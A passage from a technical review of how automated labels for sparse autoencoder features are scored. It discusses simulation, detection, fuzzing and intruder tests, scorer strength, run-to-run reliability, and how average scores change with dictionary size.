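| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| New prompt | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| New prompt | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

With either set of labels, the larger dictionary scored lower, and clarity fell most. Puri and colleagues suspect that the explainer describes finer concepts poorly. The two SAEs also differ in L0 (71 and 114), so width may not be the only cause. But the new labels for the larger dictionary scored higher than the Neuronpedia labels for the smaller one on all three measures, so changing the labelling procedure made as much difference as changing the dictionary.

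The choice of explainer had a large effect too. Replacing the smallest model tested, Llama 3.2 1B, with GPT-4o raised clarity from 0.39 to 0.61 and purity from 0.35 to 0.73 for the same features. But training an explainer on simulation scores may lead it to reproduce their faults. Other researchers had fine-tuned a model on the labels with the best simulation scores. Puri and colleagues found that many of the labels this model produced had low purity, and that the 10% with the highest simulation scores had lower purity than the rest.

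### Testing a feature without a label

Another way to separate the two explanations is to leave out the label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell from examples what belongs and what doesn't, even if its meaning doesn't fit into a short phrase. In their main test, intruder detection, a judge sees five passages with marked tokens and has to pick the one that does not activate the feature at all. The other four activate it at a similar strength. Guessing is right 20% of the time.

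The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features of SAEs for a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 65% of the time, and 78% on the strongest passages. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, though it usually scored somewhat lower. Language models can therefore stand in for humans on this test, at least on a small sample judged by the test's designers.

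A feature with high intruder accuracy and a low label score probably has a bad label. This can happen because the scores agree only partly. Human intruder accuracy correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.50 with detection on the same features.

A low intruder score is less informative than it seems, and a feature with a high score can still have several unrelated uses. Suppose a feature has two unrelated, equally common uses, and a perfect judge groups the passages by use. In half of the trials, three activating passages share a use and the fourth doesn't, so the judge has to guess between the fourth and the intruder. In the other trials, the intruder is obvious. Accuracy would be 75%, or 46% with four such uses. If the uses also differ in activation strength, the test may miss the mixture, because all four activating passages come from the same tenth of the activation distribution.

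Paulo and Belrose tested this possibility by using an activating passage from a different tenth as the intruder. When four passages came from the top tenth and the intruder from the bottom, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time, well above chance. For many features, the top and bottom passages must therefore differ visibly, which is also why labels written only from the top fail further down. When the four passages came from the bottom tenth and the intruder from the top, accuracy fell to about 13%, below chance, so the difference is not simply one of degree.

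Intruder detection provides little information about granularity, because an ordinary intruder is a passage that activates other features and is usually about something else. Passages that activate the broad base64 feature, or any of the narrower ones that replace it, would be easy to tell apart from a passage about cooking. The test can show that a feature is coherent, but not that its label has the right breadth.

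### Features best described by their output

Some features have no simple description in terms of input because their role is to influence what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma 2 9B feature that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires wherever such words are likely to follow, and describing those places would require approximating much of the model's computation. Its label had a detection score of 0.6. In another model, EleutherAI found a feature that fires on assorted function words and punctuation. Llama could not explain it from the examples until it was also given the tokens the feature promotes, such as "her", "she" and "herself".

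To score descriptions of this kind, Paulo and colleagues amplify the feature while the model writes, then measure how much the resulting text raises the probability of the label. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. But an output-based label does not replace an input-based one. Puri and colleagues built labels from the ten words a feature promotes most. These labels were best at predicting the effect of amplifying the feature, scoring 0.29 against 0.21 for the team's usual labels, but they scored only 0.38 on clarity, against 0.57.

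An output feature can look incoherent in every test based on input even if it does one narrow thing, such as raising the probability of feminine pronouns. Its label scores poorly, and an intruder is hard to spot among passages that share only their likely next word.

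## How the simulator model and repeated runs move the score

A correct label can also score poorly because the scorer applies it badly. Let $\hat{a}^*$ be the predictions that a perfect reader would make from the label, and $\hat{a}$ the predictions that the simulator makes. If the simulator's errors have no correlation with the true activations or with the perfect predictions, the score is

$$r(a,\hat{a}) = \rho\; r(a,\hat{a}^*)$$

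where $\rho$ is the correlation between the simulator's predictions and the perfect ones. With a $\rho$ of 0.6, a perfect label scores 0.6 and a label that deserves 0.5 scores 0.3. A weak simulator therefore caps every score and also shrinks the differences between labels.

### Simulator and scorer size

Bills and colleagues tested simulators of several sizes. According to Atkinson and Feucht, larger simulators did better, but even the best did not match human performance. Scores also fell sharply as the model containing the neurons grew. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain. Alternatively, neurons in larger models may depend on distinctions too fine for the simulator to make, even with a good label.

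Researchers cannot always use the strongest simulator, because simulation needs a model whose probabilities they can read. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes simulation with GPT-3.5 for this reason.

Detection and fuzzing work with any model that can answer yes or no, but EleutherAI got different scores when it gave the same labels to scorers of different sizes. Llama and Claude gave similar results on detection, and scores from small and large models correlated across features. EleutherAI suggests that a calibration curve could convert one model's scores into another's. That would work only if using a weak scorer lowers scores about as much for narrow features as for broad ones.

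### Fine-tuned simulators

Prompting a large model to simulate is slow. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, instead fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict a neuron's activation on every token from a label and a text. In the first of two training rounds, they used about 2,100 neurons, with labels picked at random from a pool of candidates. They then used the resulting simulator to choose the best label for each neuron in a new sample of 2,000, and trained a second simulator on those labels.

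One study compared labels from its automated explainer with labels from a human expert on 100 neurons. The expert could revise each label to raise its score. A prompted Llama 3.1 70B served as a second simulator.

| Source of the labels | Fine-tuned 8B simulator | Prompted 70B simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Automated explainer | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.34 |

Changing the simulator moved the average score by more than 0.2, while changing the source of the labels moved it by about 0.05. For both sets of labels, the prompted simulator's average was 62% of the fine-tuned simulator's. The formula above predicts a constant ratio if neither simulator favours one set. Both simulators also gave the automated labels the higher average, so the choice of simulator mattered little for comparing the labels, but scores from different simulators are not directly comparable.

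Fine-tuning could raise the small model's scores without making it better at interpreting labels. Choi and colleagues warn that a simulator can learn uninterpretable patterns linking labels to activations, so labels that make less sense to people could score higher. A fine-tuned simulator may also learn which tokens tend to activate neurons regardless of the label. Scoring it with shuffled labels, the control Chen used, would show how much this contributes to the score.

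In this pipeline the simulator also affects which label is chosen, because its scores decide the selection. For each neuron, Choi and colleagues generated 25 candidate labels and kept the one with the highest score. Of the 25 test texts, 20 were the neuron's strongest and five were random, included to penalise broad labels. As shown earlier, five random texts rarely contain a near miss for a rare unit. If the simulator also treats the labels "stop" and "stop after don't" alike, the more precise label has no advantage in the selection. Choi and colleagues concluded from pilot use of their labels that applications such as steering a model need precise labels and a score based on precision.

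### Why the cap may be lower for narrow features

The formula with $\rho$ treats every label as equally easy to apply. Narrow features often depend on a distinction that a weak scorer misses. Suppose a label is exactly right for a rare on-off feature, and that natural text contains $m$ lookalike tokens for every real firing. The scorer predicts 1 on the real firings and some level $u$ on the lookalikes. The correlation is then nearly

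$$r \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+m u^2}}$$

In the earlier example, there are 80 inactive uses of "stop" for every 20 active ones, so $m$ is 4. A scorer that ignores the preceding word predicts 1 on every use, so it gives the correct label a score of 0.45, the same as the over-broad label "stop".

| Lookalikes per firing | Scorer half-fooled by lookalikes ($u=0.5$) | Slightly fooled ($u=0.2$) | Fully fooled ($u=1$) |
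|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| 63 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

All the labels in this table are correct. The last row describes a feature that splits into 64 equally common parts, so that each part has 63 lookalikes for every firing of its own. Even a scorer that is only slightly misled by lookalikes gives each part's correct label a score of 0.53. The same scorer would give the single broad feature's label a score close to 1, because that feature would have few lookalikes.

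A weak scorer probably lowers a wide dictionary's scores more where its features split by context or meaning than where they split by token. For example, even a weak scorer can apply the labels of the base64 features for letters and for digits, but it would have to decode the strings to apply the label of the feature for base64 strings that decode to readable text.

The effect of a weak scorer also depends on the test texts. A top-and-random set for a rare feature contains almost no near misses, so a scorer that ignores context gives both "stop" and the precise label a score close to 1. Adding near misses lets a good scorer separate the two labels, but a weak scorer will then give the precise label a lower score. Researchers who make the test texts harder may therefore need a stronger scorer too. Otherwise, the scorer's weakness will give small dictionaries an unfair advantage.

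None of the studies named here has varied both scorer strength and dictionary size, though such a study may exist. It would keep the labels and texts fixed, score a small and a large dictionary with both a weak and a strong model, and check whether the stronger model raises the large dictionary's average score more than the small one's.

### Four ways to repeat a measurement

van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed and varied other parts of the pipeline. They used SAEs for two language models, the small research model Pythia-160M and the multilingual Swiss model Apertus-8B. For most tests they aimed for about 250 features, and they drew passages of 32 tokens from samples of 10,000 per corpus. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They changed one thing at a time:

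- the corpus, which was the Pile (the SAEs' training data), the web text collection C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub
- the draw, meaning which ten passages they sampled from a feature's 100 strongest, with five draws per feature
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each label beside the original

They measured simulation, detection, fuzzing and the purity score from *FADE* each time. If a score reflects something about the feature, a feature that does well in one run should also do well in the next. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this:

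$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance describes how much features differ from each other, and the second how much one feature's score changes between runs. If the standard deviation is 0.2 between features and 0.1 between runs of the same feature, the ICC is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.4 instead, the ICC drops to 0.2. Van der Ben and colleagues call values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor. An estimate from a limited sample can be negative, although the true ratio cannot, when features differ less than expected from the variation between runs.

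Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

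Simulation and detection scores barely change when a label is paraphrased, which suggests that the scorer responds to the label's meaning. But a feature's simulation score changes almost completely with a new draw of passages, and the label has little to do with this. For one Pythia feature, three of five draws produced the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", with simulation scores of 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. The feature's detection score was 0.650 in all five draws.

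A low ICC across corpora is less worrying, since a feature may really behave differently in code than in an encyclopedia. But the features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile and on C4 also hardly overlapped, even though both corpora consist largely of general text.

The fuzzing row for wording may not support van der Ben and colleagues' inference that fuzzing responds to surface wording. The average fuzzing score was only about 0.56 on Pythia and 0.52 on Apertus, where 0.5 is chance. If nearly all features score close to chance, their scores hardly differ, and the ICC will be low even if a paraphrase changes them little.

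### A shift that affects every feature at once

The average scores for the five draws contain a surprise.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.554 | 0.559 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.623 | 0.610 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.460 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.394 | 0.398 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.302 | 0.283 |

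The simulation averages differ by up to 0.65. If each feature had its own independent random sample, averaging over 150 to 250 features would cancel most of the noise and leave differences of around 0.02. The averages also move together in two models with entirely different features, so something common to a whole draw must be shifting them. One possible cause is a random seed that picked the same ranks, in the same order, from every feature's list of strong passages. van der Ben and colleagues attribute the instability to the evaluation passages, but that alone does not explain why the averages for both models move together.

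Their version of the ICC for draws counts a shared shift as variation within each feature. Removing the shift gives an ICC for simulation of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. This is a rough recalculation from the published averages and standard deviations, and is not part of their study. These values are still poor, so draws do reorder the features, but the shift probably explains why the published estimates fall slightly below zero.

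Their simulation test may also be noisier than the usual kind. They describe it as predicting the activation on each token, but in their appendix they prompt the simulator for one number per text. When the true correlation is zero, the measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.33 with ten texts and about 0.23 with twenty. Scoring every token of the same texts would give many more data points, so these results may overstate how unstable the original simulation score is.

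### Stable averages and unstable rankings

The average score can stay the same even when the scores of individual features change. If four features score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in one run and 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the next, the average is 0.5 both times, but their ranking reverses. In a milder case, the average detection score on Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora, while the ICC was 0.151.

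To measure the effect at the top of the ranking, van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten best features from each pair of runs. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, then divided the result by the value expected from random lists, so a ratio of 1 is chance. When the draw changed, the ratio for simulation was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. With about 250 features, two random lists of ten share fewer than one feature on average.

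When the labels were paraphrased, simulation scoring gave ratios of 28 and 44, which means that roughly seven and nine of the top ten features stayed the same. With a new explainer, only about four and two did. Under detection scoring, only one of the ten best Pythia features stayed in the top ten when the explainer changed, even though the ICC was 0.747. The detection scores in the published examples are all multiples of 0.05, so ties or near-ties may determine which features make the top ten.

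Someone choosing a feature to steer a model needs a reliable ranking of features, while someone comparing two dictionaries needs only reliable average scores. Averaging over more features reduces the effect of variation that is independent between features, but not of a shift shared by a whole run.

### Architecture and dictionary size

van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs: the standard one with a sparsity penalty, BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries together. Their main text attributes 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores to the draw and less than 7% to architecture. A table in their appendix instead gives 50% and 2%. By either account the draw matters far more.

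The shares of the five sources (corpus, draw, explainer, wording and architecture) add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for differences between features. The percentages so appear to show only how the variance that remains after removing those differences is split between the pipeline and the architecture. The shift between draws probably accounts for much of the draw's share.

Some differences between the designs were not negligible, but they were inconsistent across models. On Pythia, the standard SAE had the highest average simulation score at 0.756, followed by BatchTopK at 0.682 and Matryoshka at 0.602. On Apertus, Matryoshka scored highest at 0.675, followed by the standard SAE at 0.637 and BatchTopK at 0.508. A researcher's conclusion about Matryoshka could therefore have depended on which model they tested.

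The study does not test the effect of dictionary size. Its setup mentions "three SAEs of varying sizes for both models", but according to the appendix all three Pythia dictionaries have 16,384 features. On Apertus, two have 65,536 and the Matryoshka dictionary has 51,200, reduced to save computation. Any effect of that smaller size cannot be separated from the effect of the design.

The sampling is relevant to dictionary size, though. To find about 250 features active enough to test, the researchers sampled 300 from the Pythia dictionary and 2,000 from the much wider Apertus one. They also set a minimum activation for each model, so rarity may not be the only reason most Apertus features dropped out. An average over the remaining features represents most of the Pythia dictionary but only about an eighth of the Apertus one. Requiring ten activating passages per feature would have removed about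 half of those remaining features.

### Limits of the study

The biggest gap for questions of granularity is that Gemini Flash scored every label, so the experiments cannot show whether a stronger model would produce more stable results or treat narrow features differently. The recommended reporting checklist covers the corpus, the sampling, the number of draws, the explainer and a measure of stability, but omits the scorer. It should include the scorer because the averages of Choi and colleagues changed so much with the simulator.

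Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, and a model may process its own wording more easily. When GPT-4o mini wrote them for Pythia, the ICC for simulation fell only from 0.860 to 0.797, but the ICC for purity fell from 0.650 to 0.459. The two explainers have similar ability, so the results probably understate how much scores would change with a much weaker or stronger one. The study covered only one layer of each language model, with 100 to 267 features per condition. It tested whether scores repeat, but not whether they measure interpretability.

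Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers check their own scores by repeating the evaluation with several draws. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the lists of best features overlap by less than twice the amount expected by chance.

### How many features a comparison needs

Even without any shift between runs, detecting a small difference between two dictionaries takes a large sample. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of scores between features and $\delta$ the true difference between the two averages. The number of features needed from each dictionary is

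$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Difference between averages | Features needed per dictionary |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 100 |
| 0.05 | about 390 |
| 0.02 | about 2,450 |
| 0.01 | about 9,800 |

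With 1,000 features per dictionary, the number in *Beyond Token Scale*, we can reliably detect a difference of about 0.03 between two dictionaries' mean scores. With 250 features, the smallest difference we can reliably detect is about 0.06. The number of features needed depends as much on the spread of the scores as on the size of the difference. The simulation scores of the Matryoshka dictionary on Pythia had a standard deviation of 0.435, and if both dictionaries varied that much, detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 7,400 features from each.

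Scoring more features does not average out a shift that affects a whole run. If separate runs shift the average score with a standard deviation of only 0.02, and each dictionary gets its own runs, detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 16 runs per dictionary, even with unlimited features. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, the shifts between draws had a standard deviation of more than 0.2. Scoring both dictionaries with the same seeds and settings would cancel the shift if it affects them equally, and repeating the comparison with several seeds would test whether it does.

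## What happens to average scores as dictionaries grow

As dictionaries grow, average scores rise slightly in two comparisons that use yes-or-no questions with random negatives, stay about level in the earliest simulation results, and fall in the comparison by Puri and colleagues described earlier. In most of these studies, L0 could change along with dictionary size. Gao and colleagues set L0 exactly and found that labels fit best with more features and fewer active ones, but their labels are token patterns that a program checks.

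| Study | Subject model | Features | L0 | Test and scorer | Small to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M | below 512 to above 512 | free to vary | simulation, GPT-3.5 | about level |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 and 131,000 | similar, not matched | fuzzing, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 to 0.76 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 and 131,000 | similar, not matched | detection, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 to 0.74 |
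| *SAEBench* | Gemma 2 2B | 4,000 to 65,000 | averaged over 40 to 200 | detection, GPT-4o mini | generally up |
| Puri and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 and 65,000 | 71 and 114 | clarity, generated texts | 0.43 to 0.29 |
| Puri and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 and 65,000 | 71 and 114 | purity, natural texts | 0.60 to 0.56 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 2,048 upwards | set exactly | token patterns, no language model | generally up, one exception |

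### What each comparison held fixed

Cunningham and colleagues found similar simulation scores across dictionary sizes, even for dictionaries with fewer features than the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M's activation vectors. They trained every dictionary on the same 20 million vectors with the same sparsity penalty, so L0 could change with size. They think the result favours large dictionaries because small ones reconstruct the activations less accurately. If features are equally interpretable at every size, a large dictionary therefore explains more of the activity in total.

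Scores described as "similar" could still differ somewhat. The main comparison of methods used 150 features per method, and with a standard deviation of 0.25, a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.08 or more. The dictionaries were also small by later standards. Elsewhere in the paper, their sizes run from half to eight times the number of dimensions, or 256 to 4,096 features for this model, and the sizes in *SAEBench* start near the upper end of that range.

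Paulo and colleagues report median scores, which are 0.03 higher for their larger dictionary on fuzzing and 0.04 higher on detection. The middle half of the scores spans about 0.2 on either test, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.15. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a difference of 0.03 between two averages then takes about 390 features per dictionary, and comparing medians takes more. Paulo and colleagues usually tested just over 500 features, so the gap is close to the smallest they could detect. Changing the corpus can move an average by more than this. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, average simulation scores on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four corpora.

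The two dictionaries may also differ in more than size. An SAE can read either the output of a layer's feed-forward part or the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. For Gemma, the researchers had 16,000-feature dictionaries for both places but 131,000-feature dictionaries only for the residual stream, and they do not specify which kind of small dictionary they compared with the large one. They report that residual-stream SAEs scored higher for both Gemma and Llama. Because their results include only one Gemma dictionary of each size, this statement makes sense for Gemma only if the small dictionary was a feed-forward one.

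If so, location could account for most or all of the gap. For Llama 3.1 8B, both dictionaries had 262,000 features. The residual-stream dictionary scored 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection, while the feed-forward one scored 0.79 on both. These differences of 0.02 and 0.04 are nearly the same as those the study attributes to size.

L0 was closer across the dictionaries, though not equal. Averaged over Gemma's 42 layers, it was about 43 in the large dictionaries, 39 in the small residual-stream ones and 47 in the small feed-forward ones. Single layers differed more, and in layer 32 L0 was 51 in the large dictionary and 34 in the small residual-stream one.

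Random negatives give the larger dictionary a further advantage, because they include fewer near misses when features are rarer. With these L0 values, the average feature is active in up to 7.3% of 32-token passages in the small residual-stream dictionary and 1.1% in the large one. Suppose every label in both dictionaries covers twice as many passages as it should, and the scorer applies each label exactly. Balanced accuracy then falls by 0.040 in the small dictionary and 0.005 in the large one, a difference about as big as the gap in the study. Equally faulty labels could therefore have produced the same result, although this illustration uses average features and does not show how broad the real labels were.

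### The benchmark result

*SAEBench* covers more designs, comparing seven kinds of SAE with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, all trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The interpretability score generally rose with size for all seven. Each average combines SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. Designs that rely on a sparsity penalty do not hit their target L0 exactly, so the mix of L0 values within that range can differ from one size to the next. This could affect the averages, because *SAEBench* also reports that a lower L0 often helps interpretability.

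The score is the fraction of 14 sequences that GPT-4o mini correctly judges as active or inactive for each feature: ten random ones, two that activate the feature most strongly and two sampled in proportion to activation. If none of the ten random sequences activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71, and one that uses the label to identify two of the four activating sequences, with no false positives, scores 0.86. Features in a small dictionary fire more often, so more of their random sequences may be active, which would lower the score of a judge that always answers "no". The average score could therefore rise with dictionary size even if the labels did not improve.

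The training schedule has the opposite effect. At an L0 of 80, the average feature fires about 9.8 million times during training in the smallest dictionary but only about 610,000 times in the largest. The researchers caution that longer training may be worthwhile for large dictionaries, so their features may have been less fully trained than those in small ones.

Other scores in the benchmark got worse as dictionaries grew. Absorption increased in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Another test takes a classifier that has learned to recognise professions partly from gender, and measures how well deleting a few features removes that influence. Most designs did worse on this test at larger sizes, even when the researchers varied how many features they deleted.

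These results are compatible with rising label scores, because a test on ten random sequences will seldom reveal the cases a feature misses because of absorption. The researchers describe larger dictionaries as having more interpretable features but poorer separation of concepts, and the claim about interpretability depends on this test.

### Token patterns and generated texts

Scarce near misses cannot explain the result of Gao and colleagues, because their token patterns can be checked for both precision and recall with little compute. Their SAEs keep exactly the $k$ largest activations on each token, so the team could also vary the total number of features separately from the number active on each token. Patterns fitted best in dictionaries with many features and a small $k$.

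The exception was a dictionary of 2,048 features with 512 active at a time, so the average feature fires on a quarter of all tokens. Many fire much more often. For a feature that is active on 90% of tokens, a pattern that matches every token has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.9, even though it doesn't explain what the feature represents. Gao and colleagues attribute the dictionary's ease of explanation on average to this density.

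Narrow features probably suit the method because the program builds each label from at most 16 activating examples. These can cover a feature for one phrase, such as "don't stop", but only a small part of a feature for a broad topic such as encouragement, which takes hundreds of patterns to cover. A wide, sparse dictionary can therefore score well because more of its features follow short token patterns, even though an English label might describe the broader features of a small dictionary just as accurately.

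The design of the SAE also affects scores. At the same size and a similar L0, the recall of patterns was more than 1.5 times as high for SAEs that keep the $k$ largest activations as for the older design with a sparsity penalty, and precision was only slightly lower. A comparison of sizes that also changes the design would mix the two effects.

In the comparison by Puri and colleagues, clarity may have fallen much more than purity because the generated texts used to score clarity include near misses. That does not explain why purity and responsiveness also fell, since both use natural texts. The different L0 values and the explainer's trouble with finer concepts could have caused those declines. The evidence on dictionary size is mixed, and the direction of the trend depends heavily on the test.

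### Features that never get a score

An average covers only the features that fire often enough to test. In the sample of 10 million tokens described earlier, about 30% of the features in the dictionary of 131,000 fired fewer than 200 times, compared with about 10% in the dictionary of 16,000. Paulo and colleagues state a cut-off of 200 firings only for their test of a feature's effect on output, but their detection test requires 100 activating passages per feature, and the rarest features don't have that many.

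Leaving these features out can reverse a comparison. Suppose a large dictionary averages 0.75 on the 70% of its features that get a score, and a small one averages 0.72 on 90%. If $c$ is the share of features with a score, $\bar{s}$ their average and $u$ the average that the remaining features would get, the average over the whole dictionary is

$$\bar{s}_{\text{all}} = c\,\bar{s} + (1-c)\,u$$

| Assumed score of the untested features | Large dictionary | Small dictionary |
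|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.525 | 0.648 |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.698 |
| 0.615 | 0.710 | 0.710 |
| same as the tested ones | 0.750 | 0.720 |

Scoring untested features as zero is harsh for a yes-or-no test, in which an uninformative label scores about 0.5. If they score 0.5 instead, the small dictionary's lead shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02. The large dictionary leads only if the untested features would average more than 0.615. For the real detection scores of 0.74 and 0.70, treated as averages and with the same shares, that threshold is 0.56. The large dictionary could therefore keep its lead on detection even if the untested features were hard to label, provided they scored somewhat better than chance.

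There is a little evidence that rarely firing features are not much harder to label than others. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data than the original corpus, only half as many features fired fewer than 200 times, so more of the rare features could be scored. If they were much harder to label, the score should have fallen, but Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.76 for the large dictionary on the Pile, compared with 0.74 on the original corpus. However, the texts also changed, and a feature that is rare on one corpus may be fairly common on the other.

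The researchers suggest that the larger dictionary learned more features specific to its training data. If so, the choice of test corpus partly explains why some features went untested, and counting those features as failures would lower the dictionary's average score because of that choice.

Dead features, which stop firing, make the problem worse. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's dictionary were alive after training. An average over live features would describe about 35% of that dictionary. In Gao and colleagues' own experiments, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

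Cunningham and colleagues had the same difficulty in feed-forward layers. In a dictionary with twice as many features as the layer had neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to test, which would leave fewer testable features than neurons.

*SAEBench* samples 1,000 live features from each SAE, so a dictionary with two thirds of its features dead can get the same average score as one with none dead. Publishing the share of live and testable features beside the average would let readers see the difference.

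In the dictionary of 131,000 features, the missing features account for less than 2% of all firings. About 39,000 features fired fewer than 200 times each, for a total of less than 8 million firings, while the whole dictionary, with an L0 of about 43, fires about 430 million times on 10 million tokens. Leaving out the rare features therefore makes little difference to a description of what the model does on ordinary text, but someone looking for an unusual topic may need exactly these features.

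### Weighting features by their activity

A plain average gives a feature that fires once in a million tokens the same weight as one that fires on every tenth token. Weighting each score $s_i$ by the feature's firing rate $p_i$ gives

$$\bar{s}_{\text{use}} = \frac{1}{L_0}\sum_i p_i s_i$$

The weights $p_i/L_0$ add up to 1 because the firing rates add up to $L_0$, so the weighted average is the expected score of the feature behind a randomly chosen firing. Suppose one feature fires on 10% of tokens and scores 0.6, while ten others fire on 0.1% each and score 0.8. The plain average is 0.78 and the weighted average is 0.62. Adding more rare, well-labelled features would raise the plain average substantially but barely change the weighted one.

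Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, weight by strength as well as frequency. They define the dominance of feature $i$ on an input $x$ as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

They then average this share over inputs and divide each dictionary's features into quarters, from most to least dominant. Across their dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten features that fire most often supply a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs.

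Zhang and Wang's test gives a language model the label and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range. The model must rank the texts by activation, and only a perfect order counts, so guessing would succeed one time in six. In a check with 80 artificial features, they swapped the high and middle activations in a label's description without changing when the feature fires. Their test scored the correct description higher for all 80, while yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

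Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter averaged 61.8% and the other three quarters averaged 64.1%. The most dominant quarter scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs. The gap is small, so weighting by activation has a limited effect on the overall average. The equally weighted average is 63.5%, and it would fall by only 1.7 points even if the most dominant quarter carried all of the activation, unless scores also vary strongly within that quarter.

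The effect is bigger for some designs. In BatchTopK SAEs, dominant features scored 5.9 points lower than the rest, so weighting could lower the average by up to 4.4 points. In Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, dominant features scored slightly higher than the rest, but the difference was not significant. Zhang and Wang suspect this is because those SAEs have a high L0. Since the effect varies by design, changing the weights could change how the designs compare.

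The gap is probably not a side effect of firing rate or of one judge. It persisted when Zhang and Wang compared dominant features with others that fire about as often, when they asked for longer labels, and when they crossed two explainers with two judges on six SAEs. They also trained 210 small SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, so scoring needed no language model. Dominant features were again less likely to fire within a single concept.

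These results concern features within a dictionary, so they do not establish how the gap changes as a dictionary grows. Sparsity is a more immediate concern because dictionaries with a lower L0 tended to have more dominant top features. This held for 17 of 18 combinations of size and design on GPT-2 small. If a study compares a wide, sparse dictionary with a narrow, dense one, a plain average may hide more of the activity in the sparse dictionary.

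Near-duplicate features also affect the count. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many close matches in decoder direction as the average active feature. Zhang and Wang describe two such features in a dictionary of 65,000 for Pythia-160M, one that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessive words such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample and fired together only seven times, yet adding either to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its output. An input-based test could count both as accurately labeled, even though they write almost the same information. If wider dictionaries contain more such pairs, a high average score will overstate how many separate concepts the dictionaries represent.

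### Controls without learned structure

An untrained dictionary provides a baseline for interpreting a rising average. Paulo and colleagues built one from 131,072 random directions and kept the 50 largest activations on each token, about as many as in the trained SAEs. Its labels had median scores of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, while labels assigned at random scored 0.51 on both. The trained dictionary of the same size scored 0.76 and 0.74, so size and sparsity alone do not produce high scores on these tests.

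Sparsity may still account for a small part of the difference between sizes. The same researchers scored the neurons of Gemma 2 9B twice, first counting the 256 most active neurons on each token and then only the top 32, so that each neuron counted as active about an eighth as often. Fuzzing rose from 0.59 to 0.62 and detection from 0.57 to 0.59. Going from 16,000 to 131,000 features at a similar L0 also reduces the average firing rate about eightfold, and the two scores rose by 0.03 and 0.04. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the neurons gained at most 0.01, so this explanation does not hold for every model.

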